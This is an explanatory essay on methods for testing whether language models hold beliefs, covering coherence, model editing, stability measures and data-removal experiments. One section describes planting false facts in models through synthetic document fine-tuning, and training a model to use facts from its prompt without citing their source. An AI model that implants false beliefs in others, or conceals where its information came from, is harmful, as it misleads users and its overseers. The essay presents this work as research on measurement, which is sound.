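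The tester records ten beliefs, and the model assigns each a probability of 0.95. If the statements are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one is false. With 14 such statements, an error is more likely than not. If the ten statements aren't independent, the probability that all are true can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95, so it can't be calculated from the separate scores alone.

Those ten statements could all be true together, but when answers exclude one another, the same cut-off can produce a contradiction. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.05 to each of 20 cities as Dante's birthplace, for a total of 1. Each statement "Dante was not born in this city" then gets 0.95, so the tester accepts all 20 denials and also accepts that he was born in one of the 20 cities. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox, after a lottery in which each ticket will probably lose but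 one will win.

A higher cut-off can prevent this for a particular set. If $n$ statements can't all be true, their probabilities add up to at most $n-1$, so at least one of them is no higher than

$$\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Any cut-off above that value excludes at least one of the statements. The value is 0.5 for Florence and Rome, and about 0.952 for the 21 statements in the lottery example. No cut-off below 1 is high enough for sets of every size. The tester should therefore ask about a combination of statements directly, rather than assume the model believes it because each statement was accepted separately.

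In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) argue that training on many people's texts can make a language model contradict itself. They gave the multilingual model XLM-R sentences such as "Warsaw lies [MASK] of Berlin." Its answers put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw, which is impossible.

Their explanation is that a model's confidence in a sentence follows how often its training texts affirm that sentence. This amounts to holding a separate vote on each sentence, and separate votes can contradict one another even when no voter does. Three invented writers are enough to reproduce the model's answers:

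| Writer | Order from north to south | Warsaw north of Berlin? | Berlin north of Paris? | Paris north of Warsaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Warsaw, Berlin, Paris | yes | yes | no |
| Second | Berlin, Paris, Warsaw | no | yes | yes |
| Third | Paris, Warsaw, Berlin | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | none fits | yes | yes | yes |

To test the explanation, Betz and Richardson simulated 120 groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of 200 objects, and each group produced 101,000 short texts in an artificial language. They trained a new model on each group's texts, then hid the symbol for the relation between two objects and read the model's probability for the missing symbol.

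When more than two-thirds of the authors held and could express a view on a sentence, this probability typically differed from their share of votes by 10 to 15 percentage points. When no author could express a view, it typically differed by 34 to 44 points. The models' contradictions were about as frequent and as severe as those in the groups' votes.

The experiment supports the explanation for these small models. But a contradictory majority doesn't mean that the probabilities are incoherent. In the table, each sentence gets two-thirds of the votes, and these three probabilities are coherent because each is the chance that a writer picked at random voted for that sentence. The contradiction appears only when a tester accepts every sentence with a probability above one half. Betz and Richardson's measure of inconsistency is stricter than probability theory. For three statements that can't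 all be true, it counts a violation whenever the two lowest scores add up to more than 1, whereas probability theory requires only that all three add up to at most 2. Some of the inconsistency they report may come from the measure. They also leave open whether the contradictions of large models trained on ordinary text arise in the same way as those of the small models.

### What an output needs before it counts as a belief

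Coherence is a demanding standard, and researchers disagree about whether an answer has to meet it to count as a belief. The least demanding standard is that the answer stays the same when the wording of the sentence changes. BERT's answer that Microsoft made Yahoo! Messenger meets this weaker standard.

Kassner and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a system believes that eagles are birds if it answers different wordings of the question consistently and also gets the implications right, such as that eagles lay eggs. If the standard applied strictly to everything someone says, hardly anyone would count as having beliefs, since people contradict themselves too. The standard is more workable if the tester checks only close and obvious implications.

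Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, treat coherence as something that a believer ought to have and not as part of what makes a state a belief. They first connect a model's token probabilities to a whole statement by asking "Is it the case that p?" They add up the probabilities of every way of agreeing, from "yes" to "I couldn't agree more", and call the total $as(p)$. The total for every way of disagreeing is $ds(p)$. The strength of belief, or credence, then has the same form as the true/false score:

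$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

They don't count phrases such as "I am quite sure", because a tester may later want to check whether such phrases match the credence. In practice, "yes" and "no" alone may be close enough.

A preference for "yes" distorts this score too, because a model that always says "yes" would have a high credence in every statement and its negation. Hofweber and colleagues would call such a model irrational.

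They do have an argument for why incoherent credences are a fault in anything that aims at truth. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in a statement and 0.4 in its negation. The table compares its Brier score, added up over both statements, with that of a coherent pair (lower is better):

| Credences | Score if the statement is true | Score if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
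| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The coherent pair is more accurate either way. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the facts are.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a numerical score isn't enough for belief, because a belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. Training on ordinary text only rewards a model for predicting the text, whether or not it is true, so they conclude that models with no other training generally have no beliefs. A model may acquire them if its developers also reward truthful answers, connect it to the world through a camera, or train it on text selected for being true. By this standard, BERT's answer about Yahoo! Messenger is probably not a belief, but the same answer from a chat assistant could be. The boundary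 is hard to draw because, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, people who rate a model's answers can reward only what they think is true.

Smolin and Wilder ask whether attributing a belief to a model helps to predict what it will do, setting aside what its internal states are for. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would have the higher average result. For each case, they asked the model for a probability and two other judgements of likelihood, and gave it 13 decisions to make, such as whether to take a bet.

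They then looked for one number $z$ per case, between 0 and 1, that could account for all 16 answers. For a decision $a$, the model of behaviour was

$$\log\frac{P(a=1)}{1-P(a=1)} = \alpha + \beta\,\log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the question but not on the case, and $\beta$ must be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. Without these limits, a single number could encode any behaviour.

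For the most capable models, a $z$ inferred from some of the answers ranked the others correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single probability given by these models had over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable. They also treated equivalent choices differently, and often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was a bet. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

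These results concern uncertain cases described in the prompt, not stored facts such as Dante's birthplace, but a tester can use the same method for stored facts. If the invented model believes that Dante was born in Florence, it should also choose Florence for a tour of poets' birthplaces, correct a caption that gives his birthplace as Rome, and accept a bet on Florence at suitable odds.

The accounts lead to different conclusions about the invented model. It fails the first two standards because its answers change with the wording and its scores for Florence and Rome are incoherent. Hofweber and colleagues' formula could still assign it a fairly high credence in the answer "Florence", and nobody has yet tested whether that credence predicts the model's choices.

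### Whether a model has beliefs that somebody can edit

Developers can change a model's parameters so that it gives a new answer to one question. If the old answer was a belief, we would expect the edit to change the beliefs that follow from it and leave unrelated ones alone. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits did neither reliably. With their own method, the model gave the new answer for every edited true/false statement, but it correctly answered only 75.5% of the statements that followed from those answers.

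On facts from Wikidata, 87.6% of the edits succeeded. But only 47.9% of the answers to unrelated questions about the same subject were unchanged. One pair of unrelated questions was what award Mary Good received and where she was educated. When the researchers drew a graph of which answers changed together, many of the connections made no sense.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing*, ask whether language models have editable beliefs at all. A person who learns that Dante was born in Rome would revise other views, such as which city's officials recorded his baptism. An edit that changes only the completion of "Dante was born in" looks more like replacing a phrase than revising a belief. The researchers trained a new model on partly synthetic text so they could control how much the text contradicted itself. They report that the model's probabilities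 followed the degree of incoherence in the text, but its updates fell far short of those of an ideal Bayesian agent, which revises every probability correctly given new evidence.

One reply is that an edit changes a model from outside rather than giving it evidence to respond to, so a poor result may show only that the editing tool is crude. Hofweber and colleagues add that the demand for coherence still applies after the edit. On their view, a model that aims at truth and now contradicts itself is irrational, which is different from having no beliefs. They also point out that contradictions are hard to interpret in a model trained on contradictory text, because the model may have learned that text accurately.

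A different reply, based on Smolin and Wilder's results, is that a belief can help predict a model's choices even if nobody knows how to edit it. They concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. They also found that beliefs vary within a single model. When two models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their final probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came first. Some beliefs may therefore belong to a particular conversation rather than to the parameters that an edit changes.

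These replies weaken the inference from "edits work badly" to "there are no beliefs", but they don't show that an edited answer is a belief. If an edited model says that Dante was born in Rome but still calls him a native of Florence, attributing the Rome belief to it helps predict that one sentence and little else. The tester has to repeat the exclusion and entailment tests on the edited model to find out whether the edit changed more than that sentence.

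## Reaching a verdict and testing the procedure

The results for the Dante statement conflict. Three of five wordings give Florence and the subject-free control favours Florence, but the model judges both the Florence statement and the Rome statement true. A tester who decides how to weigh these results after seeing them could argue for almost any verdict, so it is better to write down the rule for combining them before running the test.

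### One possible rule

The rule below is an illustration for single-valued relations, not a standard, and nobody has validated its round numbers. A statement is "believed" or "disbelieved" if it meets all four conditions in that verdict's column, and "undecided" otherwise.

| Test | Believed | Disbelieved |
|---|---|---|
| Wordings | The object comes first in at least 80% | The object comes first in at most 20% |
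| Subject-free control | Naming the subject multiplies the object's probability by more than any rival's | Naming the subject lowers the statement's true/false score |
| True/false question | Corrected score above 0.5 | Corrected score below 0.5 |
| Related statements | Every incompatible rival scores below 0.5 | "It is false that…" scores above 0.5 |

The control should include only rivals that already have a reasonable probability.

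The conditions for "disbelieved" depend mostly on the true/false question because a low rank is weak evidence. They also don't require the model to favour another answer, since a model can reject Tokyo as Dante's birthplace without having a belief about which city is right.

With the control, the rule misses beliefs that don't depend on the subject, such as the belief that Dante was born on Earth. A tester who wants to count such beliefs can drop the control from the rule and report the control's result separately.

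These are the invented model's results for "Dante was born in Florence":

| Condition for "believed" | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| First in at least 80% of wordings | 60% | no |
| Larger rise than any rival's | 18 times, compared with 4.4 for Rome | yes |
| Accepted as true | 0.74 | yes |
| Incompatible rivals rejected | Rome accepted at 0.54 | no |

The verdict is "undecided". The Rome statement is also undecided, because Rome comes first in 40% of the wordings and the model narrowly accepts the statement as true. Under a top-3 rule alone, the verdict would have been that the model believes Dante was born in Florence, since Florence was second on the original list, and also that he was born in Rome.

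However, two small differences in the results would together have changed the verdict on Florence to "believed". If "Dante came into the world in" had produced Florence, 80% of the wordings would have done so. If the content-free statement had also scored slightly higher, Rome would have fallen below 0.5.

Using more wordings would make the verdict more reliable. Suppose a model gives Florence in 60% of all suitable wordings and the tester's sentences are independent draws from them. The model would give Florence in at least four out of five sentences 34% of the time, but in at least 16 out of 20 only 5% of the time. A model that gives Florence in 90% of all suitable wordings would meet either threshold more than 90% of the time.

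### Other ways to define the three verdicts

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* uses two thresholds, $\zeta$ and $\xi$. If $K$ stands for what a model learned in training, a statement $\phi$ is

- true for the model if $P(\phi \mid K) \ge \zeta$,
- false for the model if $P(\neg\phi \mid K) \ge \xi$,
- neither if both probabilities are below their thresholds.

Separate thresholds let a tester demand stronger evidence for one verdict than for the other. If $\zeta + \xi$ is greater than 1, only a model with incoherent probabilities can meet both thresholds, but the tester still needs a rule for that case.

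Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, also measure how well a belief holds up next to the model's other views. They use a probe on the model's activations to sort statements into beliefs, disbeliefs and suspended beliefs. Their threshold $t$ is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe classified as beliefs, so it differs between models and subject areas. The stability of a believed statement $P$ is then

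$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x}$$

where $x$ runs over all the other statements that the model doesn't disbelieve. To estimate $\Pr(P \mid x)$, they apply a probe to the sentence "Given x, P."

Their example is a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The two beliefs look equally strong, but the one about Oslo is more fragile because it has a plausible rival. The invented model's belief about Florence has the same weakness.

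Dies and colleagues tested 12 models in three subject areas. In 83.3% of the 36 combinations of model and area, less stable beliefs moved more than stabler ones with similar probabilities when a user challenged them. This is good evidence that stability captures something that a single probability misses. But stability is a poor way to detect any one rival. If there are 1,000 other statements that the model doesn't disbelieve, the Swedish one can lower $\gamma$ by only 0.001, so a tester should still check the rivals directly. The threshold also depends entirely on the weakest statement that the probe classifies as a belief, so one misclassified statement could lower it for all the others.

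### Removing facts from the training text

An answer key can't show whether any of these rules works, because it doesn't record what a model believes. *The Trilemma of Truth* gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no belief about it, so the right verdict is "undecided". A tester therefore needs models whose training text is known.

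*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, from September 2026, is the most careful recent attempt to control a model's training data. The researchers took a small model trained on English and continued its training on Persian web text from which they had deleted material on 500 chosen facts. They trained several versions, each with different deletions, and tested them in Persian with wrong options that were either random (easy) or closely related (hard). Guessing would score 20%.

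| Persian training text | Share removed | Hard options | Easy options |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without sentences that name both subject and object | 0.61% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Neutral sentences in place of those about the subject | 8.09% | 28.0% | 35.2% |
| Without random other sentences | 7.79% | 47.2% | 61.4% |

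Random deletions made almost no difference, so the lower scores come from the loss of relevant text and not from having less text overall.

With the hard options, deleting every sentence that named both the subject and the object lowered the score by 6.6 points, while deleting every mention of the subject lowered it by 14.2. The researchers suspect that the model also learns from links between neighbouring sentences, as when one sentence names Dante and the next is "He was born in Florence." So a tester who deletes only the sentences that state a fact can't assume that the model had no chance to learn it.

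Deleting every Persian mention of a subject still left the English text in place. The resulting model was right in Persian on 39.9% of the facts it got right in English, compared with 24.4% of those it got wrong in English. Some of its correct Persian answers therefore probably came from the English text rather than from lucky guesses.

Exposure doesn't guarantee learning either. For places of death, even models trained on the complete Persian text scored near or below models with no training in the test language. A rule that returned "undecided" for those facts would probably be correct.

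Even with no Persian mention of the subjects, the model scored ten points higher with the easy options than with the hard ones. A lenient rule would count some of its educated guesses as beliefs, so the test should include close alternatives to the correct answer.

A known training text shows what a model could have learned. If the text never mentioned a person, the model can't have memorized a correct answer about that person from it, though it may have inferred one from the name. Even if the text did mention the fact, the tester still has to find out whether the model learned the fact and whether it treats the fact as true.

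### Planting false facts

Another approach is to train a model on documents containing a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. If the model then gives 450°F as the baking temperature, it probably learned that from the documents, whereas a correct answer about Dante could come from many sources.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether models believe such facts or only repeat them. Their main method is synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the false fact for granted, and the tested model is then trained on them. For most experiments, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents about one fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

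They looked for three signs of belief: whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it stuck to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for true statements. For the cake fact, one task was to write code for a smart oven. Stating a false fact in the prompt often changed how the model did such tasks, but the model usually dropped the fact when challenged. Training on documents had much more durable effects, except for facts that contradicted basic knowledge.

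One of those exceptions is a useful test of any verdict rule. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A tester who gave only one of these tasks would report belief if it was the physics problems and disbelief if it was the criticism. "Undecided" seems the best verdict, and a tester can reach it only by including both kinds of question.

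Planting facts also requires controls. In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model and kept 20 more facts out of the training. The planted true facts matter because a probe might otherwise learn to recognise planted text in general. When the researchers left out the true facts, the probe flagged some of the false ones more easily, which suggests that it was partly detecting the planting.

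Planting can change a model's answers about things the documents never mention. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, asked questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional". They trained versions of Qwen3-14B on documents that presented some invented entities as real. The average score for those entities rose from 25% to 95%, but the gap between real entities and unrelated invented ones shrank from 87 to 31 points. For example, the model's probability that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55%.

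Testing only the planted names would have missed this general lean toward "real", so the tester should also ask about made-up names that were never planted, before and after the training. Nutter and colleagues reduced the damage by training an earlier version of the model that was not yet a chat assistant, then adding the resulting changes to the finished model. The gap was then 70 points, still below the original 87. Error rates measured on an altered copy may therefore not apply exactly to the original model.

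A model also should not be trained on the measure that will later be used to test it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model to treat any fact in a special part of its prompt as its own knowledge. On simple questions about facts absent from its training, the share of replies that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. They then rewarded the model directly for using facts without mentioning where they came from. This raised some scores further, but the model did slightly worse on questions that presupposed the true fact. They warn that rewarding the model this way makes their own measure harder to trust.

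### Setting thresholds and estimating errors

Planted facts allow a tester to estimate how often a rule fails. The basic design comes from *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), which trains a model on one part of an invented set of facts and withholds another. To adapt it to birthplaces, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Invent several hundred people and randomly assign each a birthplace, an employer, a school and a place of death, so that names don't give away the answers.
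2. Train a copy of the model on varied texts about half of these people, and keep the other half out of the training.
3. Choose the thresholds, such as the 80% for wordings, using employers, schools and places of death only.
4. Fix the thresholds, apply the rule to birthplaces and count the errors.

The tester should set the threshold and test it on separate relations, because facts within one relation share templates and common answers. A threshold chosen on some birthplaces could fit the quirks of "was born in" and look better than it is when tested on other birthplaces. The correction for a lean toward "true" does have to come from other birthplaces, so the tester should measure it on people who appear in neither the threshold-setting nor the final test.

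Suppose that step 4 gives these invented results, with 200 statements in each row:

| Statement | Right verdict | Believed | Disbelieved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The birthplace that the texts gave | believed | 130 | 4 | 66 |
| A different city for the same person | disbelieved | 5 | 84 | 111 |
| A city for a person the texts left out | undecided | 6 | 10 | 184 |

The rule missed 70 of the 200 taught birthplaces, or 35%. It wrongly reported belief for 3% of the statements about people the model had never read about, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 6%. It also missed disbelief in 58% of the cases in the second row and wrongly reported disbelief for 5% of those in the third.

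The 35% may overstate the rule's failures, because the model may not have learned every birthplace it was taught. The tester can check this with tasks that the rule doesn't use, such as asking the model to correct a caption about the person, and then recalculate the rate for only the facts that the model used correctly. This second rate may be too low because it leaves out weaker beliefs, so it makes sense to report both.

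The wrong cities need to be chosen as carefully as the people. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a song had held a certain place in the American singles chart in a certain week. The models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held that place a week earlier or later. A test that uses only random wrong answers will therefore make false beliefs look rarer than they are.

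Even a low error rate can leave many wrong verdicts. Let $\pi$ be the share of tested statements that the model really believes, $m$ the share of beliefs that the rule misses, and $f$ the share of other statements that it wrongly reports as believed. The share of "believed" verdicts that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}$$

With $m = 0.35$ and $f = 0.03$, the model holds 96% of the reported beliefs if it believes half of the statements tested, but only 53% if it believes one in twenty. A tester who screens thousands of obscure statements should expect a figure closer to 53%.

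A rule that always returns "undecided" would also never falsely report a belief, so error rates mean little without the share of statements left undecided. In this test, the rule left 361 of 600 statements (60%) undecided. Among the 400 statements in the first two rows, where the model had some basis for a belief, it left 44% undecided.

*The Trilemma of Truth* uses conformal prediction, which lets the tester set the error rate in advance. The tester uses labelled statements to choose cut-offs, which then give a set of possible labels for each new statement, such as "true or neither". With an error rate of 10%, the set will contain the correct label at least 90% of the time on average. A set with several labels is one way to express "undecided". The guarantee holds only if the new statements resemble the labelled ones. It applies to the labels that people assigned, so if those come from an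 answer key, it covers whether a statement is true but not whether the model believes it.

### What a published result must disclose

Other researchers can check a verdict only if the publication includes:

- the exact model version and settings, including any hidden instructions, retrieval or reasoning before the reply
- every wording the tester tried, including those dropped later, with the result for each
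- the candidate set, the alternative names accepted for each answer, and the scoring formula
- the results of the subject-free control and the size of any correction for a lean toward "true" or "false"
- the full decision rule, when the tester fixed its thresholds and on which relations, and the verdicts at nearby thresholds
- the rates of both false and missed verdicts, with the number of statements behind each and how the tester knew what the model had read
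- the share of statements left undecided
- whether anyone trained the model on the measures used to test it
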